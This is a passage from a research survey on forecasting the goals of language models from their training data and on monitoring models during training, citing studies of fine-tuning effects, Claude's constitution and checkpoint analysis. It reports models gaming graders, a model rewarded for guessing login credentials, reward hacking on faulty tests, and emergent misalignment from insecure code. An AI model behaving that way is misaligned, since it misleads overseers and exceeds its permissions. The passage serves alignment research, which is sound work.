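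Automatic methods can detect some effects that reading the data would miss. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) flagged data that would give Qwen2.5-32B a hidden tendency involving pandas, although checks of keywords and meaning had found nothing. It predicted a rate of 23.20% for this tendency, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.40%, so a developer would have known that something was wrong but greatly underestimated it. On two other models, such predictions took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time needed for fine-tuning.

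Researchers can forecast some other results of fine-tuning much better than they can forecast goals. *TuneAhead* predicts how well a model will perform its task after fine-tuning, and 95.1% of its predictions for 370 new runs were within three percentage points of the true score. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier fitted to one fine-tuning run can predict which examples other models will memorise. In both cases the forecaster knows in advance exactly what to measure, whereas researchers trying to forecast goals often don't know which behaviours to test for.

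More information doesn't always improve a forecast. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models predicted how the scores in a run would develop, and overall they did no better than assuming that the latest score would stay the same. Adding the run's full context to the scores so far increased GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets a more demanding test for predictions of misalignment. Forecasters learn from 12 weaker models, then predict how five stronger models will respond to new datasets. For comparison, the study includes a simple rule that predicts a failure if most of the weaker models showed it after training on the same data. A theory about characters would have to beat this rule to show that it adds anything to a record of past results.

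### When the intended character is part of the data

The developers' intentions are usually weak evidence about a model's goals, because they affect the model only through rewards and examples that may not match them. But developers can also train a model on a written description of the character they want. Anthropic published a new description of this kind, Claude's constitution, in January 2026. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, which post-training then brings out. Few AIs in fiction are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory, so a model trained only on existing stories would have few examples of such a character to draw on.

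Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can affect what it does, even without examples. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no demonstrations of this in training. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to pretraining data makes the resulting assistant behave better, and that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI makes it behave worse. A stated intention is therefore better evidence when the model has been trained on it, because the statement then helps cause the model's behaviour.

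If a model behaves better after reading documents about Claude's character, that is ambiguous evidence about its goals. A model that reads that Claude is honest might become honest, or it might learn that its developers reward honesty. In the experiments on o3, a late version of the model lied less after reading that its grader rewarded honesty, so a document can improve behaviour just because the model learns from it how to score well. To find out which has happened, developers would need to test the model in cases where it believes a grader rewards something the constitution rules out.

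Other parts of training can also push a model away from the description. For example, some tasks accidentally rewarded Claude for guessing login credentials, and harmful fine-tuning made models misaligned regardless of the text about AI in their pretraining data.

### Studying a model throughout its training

Developers can revise their forecasts during training. Biderman and colleagues criticise the field for treating models as finished objects and patching their faults afterwards. They want researchers to be able to forecast a model's properties, then to intervene when a training run is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the intended properties. Each ability is harder to achieve than the one before. Researchers have made some progress with memorisation. Versions of a model saved partway through training are better predictors of what the final model will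 memorise than smaller, fully trained models are.

Researchers can also use saved versions to connect a component with an ability. Trott and a colleague found that their models began to distinguish the two senses of "lamb", animal and meat, after about two billion tokens. In a small model, certain attention heads began to focus on words such as "marinated" at that point in training. Disabling those heads earlier in training made no difference, because the model hadn't yet learned the distinction.

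Trott also describes research on models that received the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. Their predictions became similar early on, then diverged, then slowly became similar again, especially in larger models. If goals followed the same pattern, large models' goals would depend less on chance, and the training data would be a better guide to them. But these studies measured predictions about words and grammar, and goals may develop differently.

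Early signs of misalignment can be misleading. Nadaf calculated that the first update from training on insecure code would favour misaligned answers slightly more than the first update from the same code written for a class. These calculations also predicted fairly well how much the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers would shift for each prompt over the next 375 steps. But when the trained models wrote their own answers, training on the version for a class led to more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than training on the insecure code (1.8–5.2%).

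Testing the behaviour during training is more direct, and would usually have revealed the hostility that came from training on insecure code early enough to stop training. Developers could test the coding assistant this way by giving every saved version a task with a faulty test, then repairing the training tests as soon as the assistant began to return wrong values. They would need this specific check because the average score could keep rising smoothly while the habit formed. Biderman and colleagues mention that smooth loss curves similarly hide sudden gains in particular skills.
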